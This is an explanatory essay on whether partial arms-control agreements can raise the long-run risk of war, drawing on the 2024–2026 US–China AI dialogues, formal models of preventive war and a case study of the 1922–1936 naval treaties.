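# Partial AI agreements between rival states and the long-run risk of conflict

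## What partial agreements are, and what the United States and China have agreed on AI

States that distrust each other sometimes agree to limit only one part of their military competition. In 1922 the main naval powers capped the total tonnage of their battleships but not of their cruisers or submarines. Fifty years later the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers without limiting how many warheads each missile could carry. Since 2024 the United States and China have made narrow agreements about artificial intelligence, and people outside government have proposed much wider ones. People usually hope that a small agreement is better than none and will lead to larger ones, but limiting only part of a competition could, over the years, make war more likely than having no agreement at all.

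A partial agreement limits some of the weapons, inputs or activities in which rivals compete and leaves others unrestricted. Nearly all arms control is partial, since no treaty has covered everything two states could fight with. An interim agreement is a partial agreement meant to hold for a set time while the parties negotiate a fuller one. The 1972 missile freeze was an interim agreement with a five-year term.

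### Limits, rules and hotlines

Agreements between rivals differ in how much they restrict. A limit on forces caps weapons, or the materials and machines needed to make them. A rule on use forbids some way of using weapons without limiting the arsenals themselves. Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, states renounced the use of poison gas in war, but several of them went on producing and storing it. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, aids communication without limiting forces or their use. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, adds that such measures are voluntary and non-binding. They are meant to help each side understand the other, so that an accident or a misreading is less likely to turn into a crisis.

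Strictly speaking, a hotline alone is not a partial agreement, because it limits nothing. It is still relevant because governments often begin with one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to cap their missile numbers.

### Verification, breakout and compute

Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping to the agreement. States can count missile silos by satellite, send inspectors into buildings, and exchange data and test a sample of it. What a state will agree to limit depends heavily on what it can check. The negotiators of 1972 counted launchers partly because satellites could detect them but could not show how many warheads each missile carried.

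Breakout is a sudden move, open or secret, beyond agreed limits before the other side can respond. The danger depends on how long the violator needs to gain a usable advantage, compared with how long the other side needs to notice and catch up. Diplomats who negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme used "breakout time" to mean the weeks or months Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

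Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Training is the long process of adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the compute used to train an AI model. Suppose the cap were 10^26 operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of full speed, would reach it in about 29 days. If the training run lasted 100 days, it would use more than three times the permitted compute, but the building would look much the same from above. A verifier would therefore have to know both how many chips the other side owned and what those chips had been doing. The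 United States and China have not agreed to any such cap.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Xu and Sun (2024) in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, they agreed to discuss their concerns and explain how each handled AI risks at home, focusing mainly on the safety of advanced systems. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. China's science and industry ministries, state planning agency and internet regulator played supporting roles in its delegation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing treated them more as one pillar of the wider relationship, rather like earlier climate talks.

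Six months later, on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan quotes this wording, which comes from the American readout, the US government's own summary of the meeting.

This rule limits how AI is used, and it covers only the decision to fire. A state could follow it and still let AI sort satellite warnings, rank targets or draft the options a president chooses from. Neither country gave up a weapon or a computer system. The sentence also gives neither side a way to check what happens inside the other's command centres. Beijing has since said more broadly that AI must stay under human control. That statement appeared in the Chinese readout of a leaders' meeting in September 2026, and Lonergan interprets it as an echo of the nuclear sentence.

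### From the Beijing summit to the New York talks

The next steps came under Donald Trump, who paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). Afterwards China announced a new dialogue on AI between the two governments. According to public accounts, they committed only to talk, which gave neither side anything to count or inspect. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain.

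The agenda stayed thin for months. In September, a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that China had not yet said publicly what it wanted from the renewed talks, leaving the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Early that month, Reuters reported that preparations were under way and that those involved saw the AI talks as a major deliverable of the leaders' next summit. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese counterparts about the American proposals. Reuters also reported that a blog affiliated with Chinese state media had insisted that restrictions on frontier AI (the most advanced models) apply equally to both countries.

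On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They mainly discussed trade but also discussed AI, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Lonergan writes that at the meeting American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that involve national security.

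### The September 2026 agreement

During Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the leaders adopted much of that proposal. The White House published the American text late on Friday night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages one after the other, and they match in substance. Both create a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and promise a communication channel between the two governments for incidents.

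The two texts differ in their labels and the date. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". Researchers usually reserve the word superintelligence for a system far more capable than any human, but here it is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text contains no sign of such an agreement. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Both governments called it the "next" exchange, so they presumably counted the New York talks as the first.

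Lonergan points out that the agreed dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's AI development or shift the balance of AI power between them, and that they come without enforcement or verification. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. The channel was also unfinished. Berkowitz could not find out which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it, or what each side would then have to tell the other. Little had changed almost two months later. Bessent had by then explained that either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident with its own models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

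At the summit, the two countries also promised that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Both governments mentioned this work in their statements, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. The planned memorandum is also a confidence-building measure, and it is not specific to AI.

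Neither government presented the dialogue as the start of a treaty. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue it but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

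### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to move the dialogue forward.

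Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he described in more than one way, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and at another that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

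These versions set different rules. Under the one about "any military decisions", a drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would need a human somewhere in the process. Under the versions about major actions or operations it might not, and nobody has published a definition of "major". The word "involved" is also vague. It could mean a person who approves each strike, one who watches and can call a halt, or perhaps only the commander who gave the order at the start. "Control", the word in the 2024 nuclear statement, is a stricter requirement, but the Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons.

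In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The passage does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone. Xinhua says the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. This does not contradict Bessent, since a general principle of human control would cover military decisions too, but so far the only source for the specific military rule is the American side's description. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

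The understanding restricts how military AI is used but does not limit weapons or models. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work in practice. How compliance would be verified is therefore also unsettled.

It is unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue planned for November took place. It had not yet taken place on 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

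### If the steps grow into limits

The United States and China have kept competing on AI while making these agreements. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

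Suppose, though, that the dialogue goes well and in a few years produces a first real limit, such as a compute cap. Each country could still improve its algorithms, buy more chips, run its finished models on more machines and put AI into more weapons. Several things might then go wrong. The cap might create a frozen balance, a ratio or ceiling that stays fixed while the parties' real power changes. Competition might shift to whatever the agreement does not limit, which is called displacement. One government might put itself in a position to break out through hidden racing, meaning secret work towards the limited capability that either breaches the agreement or prepares for leaving it. Or the agreement might lull one or both sides into reducing their vigilance or defence effort more than its real effects justified.

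Any of these could also happen to a treaty that did more good than harm. The test is to compare the outcome with the no-agreement baseline, which is what the rivals would probably have done, and the war risk they would have run, without the agreement. Could a limit on part of the AI competition leave the United States and China closer to war in the long run than no limit at all?

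## What it means for an agreement to raise the risk of war

A partial agreement raises the risk of war if, over a stated period, it makes war between the parties more likely than it would have been with no agreement. Whether it does often depends on the period, because an agreement can lower the risk for the first ten years of a rivalry and then raise it for the next ten.

The definition covers only how likely a war is, not how destructive it would be. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who helped found arms control theory in the early 1960s, wanted arms control to make war less likely, to make preparing for it cheaper, and to limit its violence if it came. Most analysts rank preventing war first, according to Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*. These aims can conflict. A treaty that halved both sides' arsenals might save millions of lives if war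 came, but also make war more likely. Larsen recounts that the early theorists did not think every reduction useful, and that they expected harm from agreements that ignored a country's wider security strategy.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two rivals without an agreement would face a 1 per cent risk of war each year. Their chance of staying at peace for one year is 0.99, and their chance of staying at peace for twenty is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The risk of war over the twenty years is therefore about 18 per cent.

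Now suppose they sign an agreement that halves the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent for ten years. When it expires, it leaves them with a risk of 2 per cent a year for the next ten, which is higher than if they had never signed. Their chance of staying at peace throughout is 0.995^10 × 0.98^10, or about 0.78, so the risk of war is about 22 per cent. The agreement lowers the risk of war over the full twenty years only if the yearly risk after expiry stays below about 1.5 per cent. It can do so even if the second decade is more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

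Two more invented cases show how much depends on what happens after expiry and on the baseline.

| Case | Yearly risk, years 1–10 | Yearly risk, years 11–20 | Risk of war over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Agreement, then a worse rivalry | 0.5% | 2% | 22% |
| Agreement, then a return to the old risk | 0.5% | 1% | 14% |
| No agreement, in a rivalry that worsens anyway | 1% | 2% | 26% |

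After ten years, the harmful agreement looks like a success, because the total risk of war so far is about 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without it. The total risk becomes higher with the agreement than without it only after about fifteen years. If the rivalry would have worsened anyway, the same agreement lowers the twenty-year risk from 26 per cent to 22 per cent.

A war that follows a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the treaty did harm. Suppose a historian thinks a treaty is equally likely to have left the rivals with a 22 per cent or a 14 per cent risk of war over twenty years. If war breaks out in that time, the historian should become only about 61 per cent confident that the treaty did harm, since war could also have happened at the lower risk. Twenty years of peace should lower that confidence only from 50 to about 48 per cent. Governments may also negotiate hardest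 with the rivals they fear most, in which case the danger that led to the treaty may also have led to the war.

The historical record is just as ambiguous. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that disarmament talks between the world wars did not prevent the Second World War, while the Cold War superpowers avoided fighting each other despite being heavily armed. Supporters of disarmament reply that the interwar talks never went far enough to stop the arms race, and that the movement against nuclear weapons helped end the Cold War. Internal government records, such as budgets, orders and minutes, are better evidence than the sequence of events. They can show what leaders did because of a treaty and what they had planned to do without one, though what would have happened without the treaty remains partly a guess.

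### Three views of what arms control is for

Whether an agreement makes war more likely also depends on what causes wars. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that a theory of arms control has to start with those causes, and Maurer follows him by matching three common explanations of war with three purposes for arms control.

Some people blame war on influence groups, above all the military-industrial complex, which lobbies for confrontation and makes violence seem normal. They see disarmament as the purpose of arms control, and by disarmament they mean reducing weapons and, more importantly, weakening the organisations and habits of mind behind them. They expect this to take a long time and will accept a narrow treaty as a step towards it. Many of them praise the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although it covered only two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between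 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

Others blame weapons, particularly those that give an advantage to whoever attacks first. They want arms control to bring stability by limiting weapons that threaten the other side's ability to retaliate and allowing those, such as missile submarines, that can survive an attack. Maurer notes that they tend to distrust partial measures, which they see as missed chances to control the entire military-technical problem. They would probably still welcome a treaty that banned the most threatening weapons and left submarines alone, even though it would also be partial. They worry about treaties that leave some of the threatening weapons unrestricted.

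A third explanation is that some states are more prone to war than others because of their ideology, domestic politics or rising power. On this view, arms control should favor states that are content with the status quo. Supporters of this view treat treaties as temporary tools, which they may use to delay competition until a better moment or to shift it into a field where their own side is stronger. For them, displacing competition can be the entire purpose of a treaty, though the rival may be planning the same thing.

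People with different purposes can support the same treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build no more than two missile-defence sites each. Secretary of State William Rogers wanted to stop a technology he thought destabilising, while Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to hold back Soviet deployment until Congress would pay for a larger American system. The treaty would therefore stop being useful to Laird once the United States was ready to leave it.

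### Why a declining state might fight now

War is destructive, so two rivals should always be able to find some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers is that a rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no higher authority will hold it to that promise. A declining state may therefore fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and prefer to fight while its chances are still good, even if it does not expect a later attack.

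Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because Russia's military power was growing. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, which might have endangered Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise was not worth making because it would have been plainly unenforceable.

Powell (2006) generalized this reasoning in *War as a Commitment Problem*. In a simple two-period version, a declining state, A, and a rising state, B, divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory, in each period.

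- p1 is the probability that A wins a war fought now.
- p2 is the probability that A wins a war fought in the second period.
- d is the weight both states give to the second period compared with the first. If d = 1, they care about both equally.
- cA and cB are the costs of a war to A and to B, in the same units as the prize.

If the states fight now, the winner takes the whole prize in both periods, so A can expect p1(1 + d) − cA from fighting.

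If A keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the entire prize, worth 1. In the second period B could fight and expect (1 − p2) − cB, so it will accept no less than that in a settlement. This leaves at most p2 + cB for A. A fights now if

p1(1 + d) − cA > 1 + d(p2 + cB).

The right-hand side assumes the best terms B could credibly offer A. B hands over everything in the first period, then offers the best deal for A that B would accept in the second. If the condition holds even on these terms, no credible offer can keep A from attacking.

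Suppose that p1 = 0.8, d = 1 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.05. Fighting now is worth 1.55 to A, and peace is worth at most 1.05 + p2. A therefore fights if p2 is below 0.5, a drop of more than 0.3 in its chance of winning. B can make up for 0.2 of the drop by giving A the whole prize now instead of the 0.8 A could expect from war, and the two sides save another 0.1 by not fighting. If B bargained harder in the second period and left A only what A could get by fighting, A would attack at any p2 below 0.6.

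Both states in this model are rational, judge each other correctly, and know the odds. But the result depends heavily on how much war harms each side. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.3, A would gain nothing by attacking even if it were certain to lose any later war.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the model fits the United States and China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk nuclear war, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

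Fearon himself doubts that AI would bring such an advantage. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even AI far more capable than people would be unlikely to let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once or build a near-perfect defence against them. If he is right, p2 would not fall very far. He still thinks war is possible. In a crisis between nuclear powers, for example over Taiwan, each side tries to show that it will run more risk than the other, and the more they care about what is at stake, the greater the danger.

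Leaders may also hope to keep an attack small, for example by limiting it to a cyberattack on the other side's AI laboratories. Another chapter of the same collection warns that limited attacks are harder to deter because they seem to require fewer resources and carry less risk, and that a small war can turn into a big one. For two nuclear powers, this seems a more plausible form of preventive war than a planned all-out attack.

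### Slowing the shift, or hiding it

An agreement can keep A's chances from falling so far. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to limit its own new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack on it. With the same costs as before, suppose that A's chance of winning would drop from 0.8 to 0.4 without an agreement. A would attack in that case, but A would not attack if a cap kept the chance from falling below 0.6.

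Even slowing the decline in A's chances of winning can prevent war. The example now has a third period, and each period counts half as much as the one before. If A's chances fall straight from 0.8 to 0.4 and stay there, fighting at once is worth 1.35 to A and peace at most 1.325, so A attacks. If they fall to 0.6 and then to 0.4, peace can be worth up to 1.475, so A waits. But this works only if leaders care less about the distant future. If they weigh all three periods equally, A attacks even when the decline is slower.

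B could also reassure A about how it would use its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its rivals if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper concludes that this would be hard if the rivals were very confident that the United States would both gain the advantage and abuse it. If they were unsure, the promise might keep them from becoming afraid enough to start a preventive conflict.

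The decline becomes dangerous if A does not see it. Suppose that inspectors check the weapons covered by the agreement each year and find nothing wrong, while B gains strength in a field they do not check. A believes that its chance of winning is steady at 0.8. Shortly before B's work produces results, A may discover that its chance is about to drop to 0.4. A could have responded to a gradual change step by step, but instead it learns of the change all at once, while attacking still looks worthwhile. Or A may discover nothing until its chance has already fallen to 0.4. By then it is too late for a preventive war, but A may still refuse concessions that it would make if it knew how weak it was.

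A compute cap could raise the risk of war. Miles Brundage writes in the Perry World House collection that better algorithms let developers get more out of a given amount of compute. Both countries could therefore stay under the cap while one developed far more capable AI, and inspectors who measured only compute would report no problem. The other country might still learn of the gap from published research or from the models themselves.

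States can hide their progress without an agreement, so an agreement raises the risk of war from hidden progress only if it gives one side more reason to hide its work or leads the other side to look less carefully.

### First strikes and miscalculation

War can also start when neither side is declining, if attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Let pf be A's probability of winning if A attacks first, and ps A's probability of winning if B attacks first. Fearon shows that if pf − ps > cA + cB, no settlement can hold without outside enforcement.

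Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.60 if it attacks first (pf) and 0.45 if B does (ps), and that the costs are again 0.05 each. A must receive at least 0.55 of the prize to prefer peace to a surprise attack. B's chance of winning is 0.55 if it attacks first, so it needs at least 0.50. These shares add up to 1.05, more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both states. Fearon compares them to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but neither of whom can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. He doubts that leaders have often faced the problem in this extreme form, even in July 1914. He thinks the advantage of striking first more often reduces the range of settlements that both sides would keep, which makes other disputes harder to resolve.

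A badly chosen limit could increase the advantage of striking first. If two countries capped their missile submarines but not the accurate land-based missiles that threaten each other's silos, each would have fewer forces that could survive an attack and more to gain from launching one. Mistaken fears can also raise the risk of war. Some analysts worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, and Rendall and colleagues point out that such worries could make states quick to launch weapons in a crisis even if they were unjustified.

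War can also result from miscalculation. States have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and they often have reasons to bluff or keep quiet. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not prove this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. Russia made no real concessions because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

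Inspections can correct such errors about whatever they cover. AI makes this more difficult because it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Better information also does not always prevent war. Powell recalls that by 1939 Britain had become increasingly confident that it faced a Germany whose demands it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war. Good inspections could prevent a war caused by miscalculation, but they could also reveal that a state is in decline and so lead it to start a preventive war.

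### The argument in premises

The case that a partial agreement can make war more likely in the long run rests on four premises.

1. The agreement leaves something important to the balance of power free, or limits it without effective checks.
2. The rivals move their competition there, or continue it in secret.
3. The competition that results is more likely to lead to war than the one they would have had without the agreement.
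4. They notice too late to correct the problem peacefully.

Every partial agreement leaves something unrestricted, often something important, and rivals usually shift their efforts there. The dispute is over whether the new competition is more dangerous than the old. If two countries cap vulnerable land-based missiles and spend the money on submarines instead, they may become safer. If they would have built the same number of unrestricted weapons without the agreement, it did not cause the danger. And if they notice the problem early, they can still amend or end the agreement before the harm becomes serious.

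Judging an agreement only by its effects on weapons and incentives can miss some of the ways it raises or lowers the risk of war. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher says analysts usually ask how a measure would change each side's incentives to attack, escalate, strike first in a crisis, cheat, or acquire weapons that the agreement does not limit. She objects that this leaves out politics, including the quality of relations between the countries and the possibility that cooperation will gradually make their security depend less on threats. The comparison with the baseline should include these political gains, as well as any distrust that a failed agreement leaves behind.

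The premises could come true in four ways:

- A frozen balance could last until one side would rather break the agreement or fight than live with it.
- Displacement could lead the rivals to weapons or activities more dangerous than the ones the agreement limits.
- Hidden racing could leave one side ready to break out before the other can respond.
- Lulling could make one side miss a growing threat, or have too little ready when the threat appears.

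## Fixing a ratio while power changes: the Washington Naval Treaty

In a frozen balance, the agreed shares stay fixed while each side's real power, meaning the forces it could build and maintain if there were no limits, keeps changing. A state that has outgrown its share will want a larger one. The agreement protects a state that could not have kept its share in an open race, but that state's position may collapse once the limits end. In Powell's model, the protected state is the one with a motive for preventive war.

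Critics of arms control have long cited the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, in which the United States, Britain and Japan fixed the ratio of their battle fleets. Japan withdrew, and less than five years after the limits lapsed, it attacked the United States and Britain.

### The terms of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which navies then measured their strength. Congress had approved the largest naval programme in American history. Japan wanted eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and its naval budget had grown almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921 (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). None of them could easily afford the race. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921 (Maurer and Maurer 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*).

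In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each navy to scrap or stop building. Five countries signed a treaty the following February. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these figures for the three largest navies:

| Tons | United States | British Empire | Japan |
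|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Capital ships kept at first | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Ceiling on aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

The ceilings are in the ratio 5:5:3, which the treaty is still known for. Many later accounts round them to 500,000 and 300,000 tons. France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons of capital ships. No party could lay down a new capital ship for ten years from November 1921, except that Britain could build two and France and Italy a few.

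The treaty limited cruisers and other smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit their number. It also barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa, but not Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's home islands.

According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the United States scrapped or gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The American figure may overstate the sacrifice, because half of the thirty ships that Hughes had offered to scrap were still under construction, and Congress might never have paid to finish them.

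The ratio understates what Japan gained from the treaty. According to Roger Dingman's history of the treaties for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, demanded the ban on fortifications in return for accepting 60 per cent. The ban meant that an American fleet sailing west to fight Japan would arrive without well-equipped forward bases. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Krepon quotes, concluded that the treaty made each country's home territory safe from the other and gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters". The United States also had an Atlantic coast to defend, so a worldwide ratio of 5 to 3 could give Japan near equality, or better, in the waters near its coast.

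### Cruisers and the London treaty

All three navies soon competed in cruisers. They built ships up to the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the Japanese navy went furthest. Sadao Asada, a historian of that navy, writes that the navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships, and that they were faster and more heavily armed than the American ones. By 1927, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. These figures come from Jon T. Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy and defended the treaties in a 1991 article.

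A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about their number and size. After the stock market crash of 1929, Britain, the United States and Japan all wanted to save money, and they tried again in London. In April 1930 they signed the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and also limited smaller ships.

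| Category | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 70% |

The Japanese navy had demanded 70 per cent. It got this overall but not in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought would decide a battle. To soften this, the United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers. Everyone therefore knew that Japan would have 72 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers in 1935 and would drop back towards 60 per cent only afterwards.

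The pause in battleship building was real. Japan completed no battleships in fifteen years, according to Hoffman. Krepon calls this "battleship holiday" a fiction because the competition had only moved to cruisers and submarines, but the London treaty closed much of the loophole for cruisers.

### How the ratio split the Japanese navy

Katō Tomosaburō thought 60 per cent was a good bargain. He told colleagues that since Japan was much weaker than Britain and the United States, "it will be to our advantage to keep them tied down". The officers he consulted in Tokyo wanted 70 per cent, but advised him that Japan could not match American numbers and that a failed conference would start a harder naval race.

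Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, a naval adviser at the conference, saw the ratio only as an insult. On the day Japan accepted it, he shouted in tears that "war with America starts now". Asada notes that Japan adopted the idea of an inevitable war with the United States just as the treaty left neither navy able to attack the other.

Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, and Katō Kanji built a faction against the treaty. By 1930 he was chief of the naval staff. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled him on the London terms only with the Emperor's help. Hamaguchi was shot six weeks after winning the Privy Council's approval and later died of the wound. Over the next few years, Katō Kanji's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

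The ratio probably strengthened the men who later wanted war by giving them a simple grievance that came up again at each conference. But they also had a programme of their own, and an open naval race that left Japan with half of America's naval strength would have given them another grievance.

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and then left the League of Nations. In December 1934 it gave the required notice that it would leave the naval treaties two years later. At a last conference in London it demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same ceiling for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936. *The Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement". The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

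### Slow rebuilding and the forecasts of 1941

The United States had not built up to the treaty limits. From 1923 to 1932, Hoffman writes, Congress authorised one aircraft carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines. President Herbert Hoover asked for no new ships. Franklin Roosevelt ordered more from 1933, and in 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships over eight years. Even so, Krepon points out that American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach the treaty limits until 1942. After Japan left, Roosevelt at first tried to draw it back into negotiations by restraining American shipbuilding.

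Germany's victories in Europe changed this. In July 1940 Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which was to increase the navy's tonnage by 70 per cent. Japanese officials could work out what would follow. Record (2009), in *Japan’s Decision for War in 1941*, gives their projections of Japanese naval tonnage as a share of American tonnage:

| Year | Japan's share |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
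| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

Record finds that these projections were correct given the building programmes of the time, leaving aside losses in battle. When Japan attacked, it was still ahead in the Pacific in every main type of warship, with ten aircraft carriers to three.

A Japanese government paper from September 1941, which Costlow quotes, argued that time favoured the United States. It predicted that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the autumn of 1942, and warned that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight. The chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, made the same argument before the Emperor on 6 September. He said that Japan would find American preparations difficult to oppose by the second half of 1942, and that "wasting time now can prove disastrous for the Empire" (Nagano, 1941, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*).

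Governments rarely leave a clearer statement of the motive for preventive war than this. But Nagano added that he was assuming war could not be avoided, and he began with the oil Japan was using up every day rather than with ships.

### Did the treaties open the window?

Costlow argues that the treaties helped create Japan's chance to attack. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next treaty might oblige it to scrap, and British admirals thought it unwise to ask for carriers while politicians were hoping for deeper cuts. The United States and Britain therefore entered the late 1930s with fleets that were too small. When they began to rebuild, Japan had a reason to strike before they finished. Costlow says that arms control contributed significantly to the conditions for the war, not that it directly caused the war.

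The naval historian John H. Maurer, on whom Costlow relies, places the blame slightly differently. He thinks British and American leaders committed a "serious strategic blunder" in the 1930s by trying to preserve the treaty system when they should have taken its end as a signal to rearm. He is criticizing their response to the treaties' failure, which is compatible with thinking that the 1922 treaty was sensible when they signed it. In their 2023 article, he and John D. Maurer also credit the treaty with stopping a costly race, and attribute its collapse to the Depression, American isolationism and the rise of Japanese militarists.

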